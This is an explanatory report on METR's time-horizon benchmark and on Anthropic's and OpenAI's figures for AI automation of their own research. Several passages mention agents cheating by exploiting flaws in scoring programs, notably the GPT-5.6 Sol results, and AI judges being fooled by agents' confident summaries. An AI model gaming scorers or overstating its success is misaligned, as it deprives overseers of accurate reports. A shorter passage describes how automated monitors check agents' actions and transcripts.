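METR first determines how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, because one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary mean. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took when checking the task for errors.

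These times may be wrong in either direction. The professionals start without any knowledge of the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. But the average leaves out people who tried for a long time and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

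Next, METR runs the AI agent six times on each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the model's successes and failures:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *P*(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 80%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

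The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may need much less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

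### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) on METR's older set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. In the formula, going from 50% to 80% requires *β* times the number of doublings to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, so *β* is 1.39/3.4, or about 0.4 per doubling.

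With this slope, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The predicted success rate is 50% at 289 minutes, 60% at 145 minutes and 69% at 72 minutes, and it reaches 90% only at about seven minutes. It is still 40% for tasks of nearly ten hours. Extending the curve to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, but that figure has little meaning. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result a lot.

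A curve this shallow suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and a 50% chance of getting through 289 minutes, it would have an 80% chance of getting through 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is less than a third of that, so it must have failed many fairly short tasks for some reason other than length.

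GPT-5's results fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much a user can gain by running the model again. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance on the mixed tasks, that figure would be only about 62%, and someone would still have to recognize which attempt was right.

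The 80% horizon has its own weakness. METR reads both the 80% and 50% horizons off one curve, so results on long tasks can change the estimate for short ones. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of the curve fitting badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it had failed every task lasting two to four hours. According to the critique, the range that mattered most for the best models also contained just 14 tasks.

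### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from this release (METR, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's website, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
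| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

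The horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, far more than any plausible measurement error. The current growth rate is much harder to determine. METR gives three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. The last column converts each to annual growth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
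| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Fits that start later give shorter doubling times, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But they use fewer models, so each model's measurement error has more effect on the estimate. The confidence interval for the fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and it fell to 89 days when METR changed the tasks and the test software. The two fits covered mostly the same models, though the newer one included fewer. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR found that the new software accounted for a relatively small part of the changes. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty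 and that the new suite is better overall.

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR (2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates. The three doubling times in the table predate the correction, which would lengthen them slightly.

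Later estimates are mostly close to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly that figure, as does Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) in its description of METR's earlier chart.

All these figures treat each doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

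This probably exaggerates the speed-up since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so its successors had most of the easy stretch ahead of them. But this can't explain the whole speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, and between it and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon doubled every 113 days. That is much faster than the long-run rate of 196 days, though a comparison of only two models is rough.

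### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models usually failed very few of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and five take 16 hours or more. With so few failures on long tasks, the data don't show the task length at which a model's success rate falls. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, and why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted publicly that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

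The human completion times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. It calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks and the AI runs, which doesn't account for errors in those estimates. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR thinks, the horizons of the best models would be roughly half as long too, and running the models more often would not reveal the error.

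The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the concern about running out of tasks is misplaced. He says plenty of room remains on the same tasks if the standard is 80% or 95% success, and that a 50% standard leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The 80% horizon is still within the suite's range. It was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using it would postpone the problem by only about two doublings, or less than a year at recent rates.

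Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret, because an agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest rate. Neither extreme is clearly right, because an agent that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to do it honestly.

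METR released a larger update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

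This agrees with the older series. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that a much slower or faster rate would also fit. METR's update extends the scale, but like the earlier suite, it relies mostly on estimates of how long tasks take people rather than timings of people completing them.

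### Clean tasks and messy research

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program can score every task, which rules out much work that requires value judgements. No task involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. AI research at a large company often has all these complications. A researcher may have to persuade colleagues to give up computing power for an experiment, and a mistake in a long training run can waste weeks of computing power. Lee adds that goals may change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

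Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, so the 30% figure matters less than the gap between messy and clean tasks.

METR largely accepts the facts behind this criticism. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work. A horizon in software also does not apply to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined similar trends in those fields. In a January 2026 note on the measure's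 limitations (METR, 2026), a main contributor to the original paper wrote that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support, though he still believes in the core results.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. If agents can handle messy tasks one-tenth as long as clean ones, and this ratio stays constant, the series still gives the right growth rate for messy tasks, but agents reach each task length later on them. With a doubling every four months, the delay is about 13 months. If the ratio falls, the series will increasingly overstate progress in real research.

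The November update included tests of some of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful for their own research, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

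The investor and author Ramez Naam argues that the gap between METR-style projections and agents' performance on real work is large and growing. He uses data from inside AI companies, including figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on how often agents complete research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The projections are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

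Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might then count as one hour inside a company. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold. Naam also projects horizons from scores on general capability indices rather than taking them from METR's measurements. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. An error in that rule would grow with each new model and could also produce a widening gap like the one Naam describes.

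## What AI companies report about automation of their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much their researchers rely on AI. OpenAI mostly counted activity, such as how long its AI agents run and how much text they produce. Anthropic had Claude judge how much of each kind of research task AI does. Both companies can observe work that benchmarks leave out, such as long training runs and changes to large private codebases. But outsiders can't see the underlying records, so they have to examine how each company produced its figures.

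### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic calls its measure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, and Mint describes it as a prototype. To list what its staff do, Anthropic sampled Slack messages and other internal work records from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic sorted these tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated them on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

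The result is about six times as detailed as Epoch AI's own list of over sixty tasks, and it comes from records instead of brainstorming. Using records helps capture routine chores that a researcher might forget to mention, but it probably works less well for decisions that people make in conversation and never write down. If a research director drops a project over lunch, the records may contain only the coding that follows. People probably still make most of these decisions, so leaving them out would make the index too high.

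In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research work was at level 4, where AI "leads", up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction.

Claude may have improved more gradually than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests, because a task counts towards the 26% only once its rating moves from 3 to 4. If Claude improved gradually on hundreds of tasks near this boundary, many would cross it within a few months. The share could also level off while Claude kept improving, if the remaining tasks were still far below the boundary.

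The percentage also depends on how a company weights the categories. It could count them equally or weight them by the hours people spend on each. Suppose ten categories of small repairs are at level 4, and an eleventh, designing the next large model, is at level 2. If every category counts equally, AI leads 91% of them. If designing the model takes half of the total hours, weighting by hours lowers the figure to 50%.

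### What "leads" implies about time saved

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures how much of the work AI does, and the same score could correspond to large or small time savings.

Amdahl's law gives a rough range for the overall speed-up in people's work. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI, with 26% at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below that. Suppose also that people only supervise level 4 work, which takes them a tenth of the original time, and that AI saves no time on the lowest 10%. The overall speed-up then depends mostly on how much time AI saves on level 3 work.

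| Speed-up on work at level 3 | Overall speed-up in people's work |
|---|---|
| None, because checking takes up the time saved | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 times | 3.9 times |

Anthropic would report the same index in all three cases. Even if level 4 work took people no time, the first figure would rise only to 1.35. The headline number is therefore a poor measure of the speed-up. The less eye-catching category, in which people still direct the work closely, could matter much more.

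AI can also lead work that nobody would otherwise have done. *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it. Although the fixes had value, converting AI-led work into saved human hours would greatly overstate how much faster the company was moving.

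### Thirty thousand agents

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person. Anthropic could hardly have people read the work of so many agents, so it has automated most of the oversight.

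Anthropic also reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all its AI research and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. If the total includes AI-driven research, then 12% of the AI-driven part is at most 6% of the total, because safety work within that part can't exceed all safety work. AI-driven research would therefore have used at most about half of Anthropic's research computing that week. A month later, however, AI was doing at least large chunks of more than 90% of the work.

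The safety share is harder to interpret. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic warned that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. A company could also raise the share without doing more safety work by training a smaller model that week.

### Agent activity at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published eleven days before Anthropic's release, that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the goal itself a year earlier and also decided what counted as reaching it.

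By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. Since 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, one agent per person running day and night would produce roughly the same ratio. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the number as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Even this interpretation is generous, because an hour of agent time may produce a day's worth of useful code or a long series of failed attempts.

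Anthropic's count of agents is hard to convert to the same unit. If its 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would put in 90,000 agent-workdays a day. With 5,000 people in research and engineering, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be 18 agent-workdays per person, about six times OpenAI's figure. The difference may be real, but the companies may also have different rules for when an agent counts as running, for example while it waits for an experiment to finish.

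OpenAI's spending figures show that its researchers use agents unevenly. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 230 working days, these amounts come to about $138,000 and $1.6 million. Heavy users also have a large effect on the agent-workdays figure, which is an average for the whole organisation, so it may not describe the typical researcher well. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, to include managers and people who build research infrastructure.

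The dollar amounts are at API prices, which are what OpenAI charges outside customers to use its models through their own software. OpenAI's direct costs, mainly chips, electricity and data centres, are normally lower because API prices include a margin. But OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve paying customers, so internal use may cost it more in lost revenue than in electricity. API prices work reasonably well for comparing researchers at one point in time but less well for measuring growth, because the figure can change when researchers switch to a more expensive model or OpenAI cuts its prices, even if agents do the same work.

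The growth in agent use is probably real, and it isn't specific to AI companies. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's spending the best illustration of how agent-based engineering grew rapidly there in 2026, as it did for "pretty much everyone else". If ordinary software companies show similar growth, high use at OpenAI is weak evidence that AI research in particular is speeding up.

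### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI examined what researchers use agents for by sorting the agents' tokens (the pieces of text that models process) into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, but technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text agents produced.

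This pattern fits what the benchmarks cover, which is best for building things and worst for deciding what to build. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent may write thousands of lines of code for a minor experiment, whereas one paragraph of advice could persuade a team to abandon a large project. Owen's interviews for Epoch AI found a similar problem with counting researchers' hours. Planning's small share of tokens therefore doesn't prove that AI has little effect on plans, though it suggests that researchers aren't handing planning over entirely. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

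OpenAI also looked at how often researchers ask each other for help. The number of posts fell in one of the main internal channels where they seek technical support. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed declining attendance, and one stopped holding them so it could work on improving its systems. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

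The drop in questions is some of the more convincing evidence in the post, even though it sounds trivial, because researchers weren't trying to improve a metric when they asked fewer questions. It suggests that agents save time both for the person with the problem and for the colleague who would have solved it. However, better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, and the channel doesn't cover harder problems that researchers discuss in meetings.

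Another measure is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. If a company doubles its chips, researchers may run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents. They may also run more experiments because each one is smaller.

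Another reason to be careful with this number is that a company can run a record number of experiments in a month when it sharply cuts back work on its most capable model, as OpenAI did in August. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work with the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for most of the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

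### Success rates on real work

Both companies also tried to measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. These success rates reflect useful output more closely than hours or dollars do, but they are harder to produce because everyday research tasks don't come with a program to score them.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at each task, and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose across these groups between January and July 2026. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, because its definition allows for human direction. However, a person has to remain available, which limits how many agents one researcher can usefully run at once.

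The share of such tasks that agents complete alone must be lower still, because the figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents succeeded at a hypothetical 60% of tasks in this group, they would complete fewer than 30% of all attempts without help. METR's time horizons come from agents working without human help, so the two kinds of success rate aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates, which probably affects research more than engineering. The classifier can confirm that an agent fixed a crash because the program runs again, but it may be months before anyone knows whether an agent was right to reject an idea. The success rates are therefore probably more informative about the kind of work that benchmarks already cover fairly well.

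Anthropic applies a stricter test than OpenAI does. A separate Claude model reads the record of each session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counts the session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A four-to-eight-hour task that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it could therefore count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code's success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

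The 76% success rate is for work Anthropic calls "open-ended", which means any problem without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The result is impressive and clearly useful, but Claude could test whether a fix worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had no such signal, so the 76% success rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that those agents did the engineering well but made no original contribution.

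The rise from 26% to 76% probably reflects a real improvement, since Anthropic also reports that staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. The size of the improvement is less certain because the tasks changed along with the models. As staff learn what Claude does well, they may stop giving it problems it tends to fail at, which would raise the success rate, but they may also try harder problems, which would lower it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

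### How much of the code AI writes

The most familiar statistic on this subject is the share of code that AI writes. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft put the share of their code written by AI at about a quarter in June 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released Claude Code in February 2025.

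These percentages depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and because software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Comparing companies' percentages is therefore of little use unless they use the same definition.

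Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The timing makes it very likely that AI caused most of the increase.

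If a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably aren't writing more code by hand than before, since Anthropic says they now mostly direct and review. This suggests that much of the remaining code comes from the automatic tools and missed attributions that Anthropic mentions, though the calculation is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer's output.

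An eightfold rise in code doesn't mean an eightfold rise in productivity, and Anthropic says its figure almost certainly overstates the gain. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and it lets people attempt low-priority projects they would otherwise have skipped. Commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the website where most of the world's software developers store their code, have risen about fourteenfold, but few people would conclude that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast. Developers made about one billion commits there in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

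The quality of the extra code matters more than the quantity. Many Anthropic employees think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though not all agree. Anthropic also tested an automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a considerable benefit. To judge how much of engineers' time the reviewer would take up, one would also need to know how often it raises false alarms, since engineers have to check each one.

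### The series side by side

The table compares the main series. The last column lists only the outside checks that the companies themselves describe.

| Series | Unit | Who or what rates it | Coverage | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research work at each automation level | Claude, with a separate Claude model as judge | Categories built from about 15,000 tasks of July 2026 | Planned, through embedded evaluators |
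| Anthropic's session success | Share of sessions that needed no correction | Claude | Claude Code sessions, by difficulty | None |
| Anthropic's code share | Share of merged lines | Automatic tracking | Production code | None |
| Anthropic's code volume | Merged lines per engineer per day | Automatic count | Merged code since 2021 | None |
| OpenAI's agent time | Agent-workdays per human workday | Usage records | Research organisation, most agent tools | None |
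| OpenAI's agent spending | Dollars per day at API prices | Usage records | Research organisation, most agent tools | None |
| OpenAI's tokens by phase | Tokens in each phase of research | OpenAI's classification | Coding agents in the research organisation | None |
| OpenAI's experiments | Experiments per active experimenter | Internal records | Since January 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's task success | Share of tasks, by estimated human time | AI classifier | Tasks with a clear outcome, January to July 2026 | None |

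The two companies report in different units, so these figures cannot show which has automated more of its research. Despite the different methods, the general pattern is the same at both companies, where use of agents rose very quickly during 2026, agents now handle much of the implementation, and people still direct most of the work.

Figures taken directly from usage records, such as total agent hours, are the most reliable because they require no judgement, but they are the least informative because they may have little to do with progress. Success rates and automation levels are more closely related to progress, but they depend on AI models' judgements of AI models' work, and an AI judge may accept an agent's confident summary too easily. If the judge always overrates agents by the same amount, the reported level will be too high but the trend will still be accurate. The trend becomes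 unreliable if newer agents are better at sounding successful, or if the company replaces the judge with a newer model partway through. The most useful safeguard would be for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks and for the company to publish how often their ratings match the AI judge's.

The agents also change quickly, so an index from August may be out of date by November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff have been using such models in their work. Outsiders can't test these models to see whether a rise in the company's figures matches a rise in capability.

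### Why the companies publish, and who checks

Both companies give public-interest reasons for publishing. OpenAI wants to inform public debate and encourage other companies to disclose similar data, and it argues that the law should require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know about the companies' development, and Raj reports that it plans to keep publishing its measurements.

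Both companies also have commercial reasons to report high figures. They sell coding agents, and high internal use is good advertising. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These incentives do not mean that companies always exaggerate.

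Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor might plausibly be higher than two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader who saw only that statement might easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

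METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR mainly studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, not whether the automation index was accurate, but its interviews provide a partial check on the index. Researchers told METR that work progressed mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, which fits an index with most work at level 3 and none at level 5. These interviews are better evidence than Claude's ratings alone, although the people interviewed also work for Anthropic.

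Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, and they may provide a more direct check. Ghaffary reports that they will come from several organisations and have a level of access comparable to that of employees, covering internal processes, systems and data. They could compare a sample of ratings with the original work records, which would be the most important check on the index.

Outsiders know less about how much of the research itself AI does at Google and Meta. Google's figure for the share of code written by AI covers its software in general, most of which is unrelated to building AI models. But METR received some non-public information about internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

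How much of this material companies will publish is still uncertain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. He also accepted that Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment make it harder for outsiders to check, but ETV Bharat quotes him as saying he thinks the company "made the right call".

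## Surveys and experiments on how much AI speeds up the work

Researchers have mostly estimated uplift by asking people or running experiments, because agent hours and lines of code don't measure it. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold gain. Some of that range reflects real differences between people, tools and dates, but much of it exists because the researchers measured different things.

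### What Anthropic's staff estimated

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which they were already using internally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with the model as they would have without any AI. According to Anthropic's paraphrase of the question in *When AI builds itself*, the comparison was for work "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This is more careful than Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey*, which asked how Claude affected people's productivity, with answers such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time, and left them to decide which work to compare.

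Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than four. In a footnote, it explains that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the definition in the question, and that METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

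Some evidence suggests that Anthropic staff overrated Mythos Preview in its first weeks. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanied it, describes several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people underrated.

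### Three ways to count the same gain

Even someone with perfect knowledge of their own work could give several correct answers to a question about uplift. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't affect the time for a document. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they finish four documents and eight code changes.

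With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on this fixed list of tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on the tasks the engineer now chooses is 12/8, or 1.5. The gain in value is between these two figures and depends on how useful the extra code changes are. In its example, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so each extra code change adds less value unless the number of documents also grows. Value then rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

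These differences are small, but they grow quickly as AI gets faster.

| Measure of uplift | AI makes code changes 2 times faster | AI makes code changes 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (the old day's tasks) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of the output | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Chosen tasks (the new day's tasks) | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last column, an engineer correctly reports that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but the output is worth only 2.24 times as much. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard that would have taken a week by hand.

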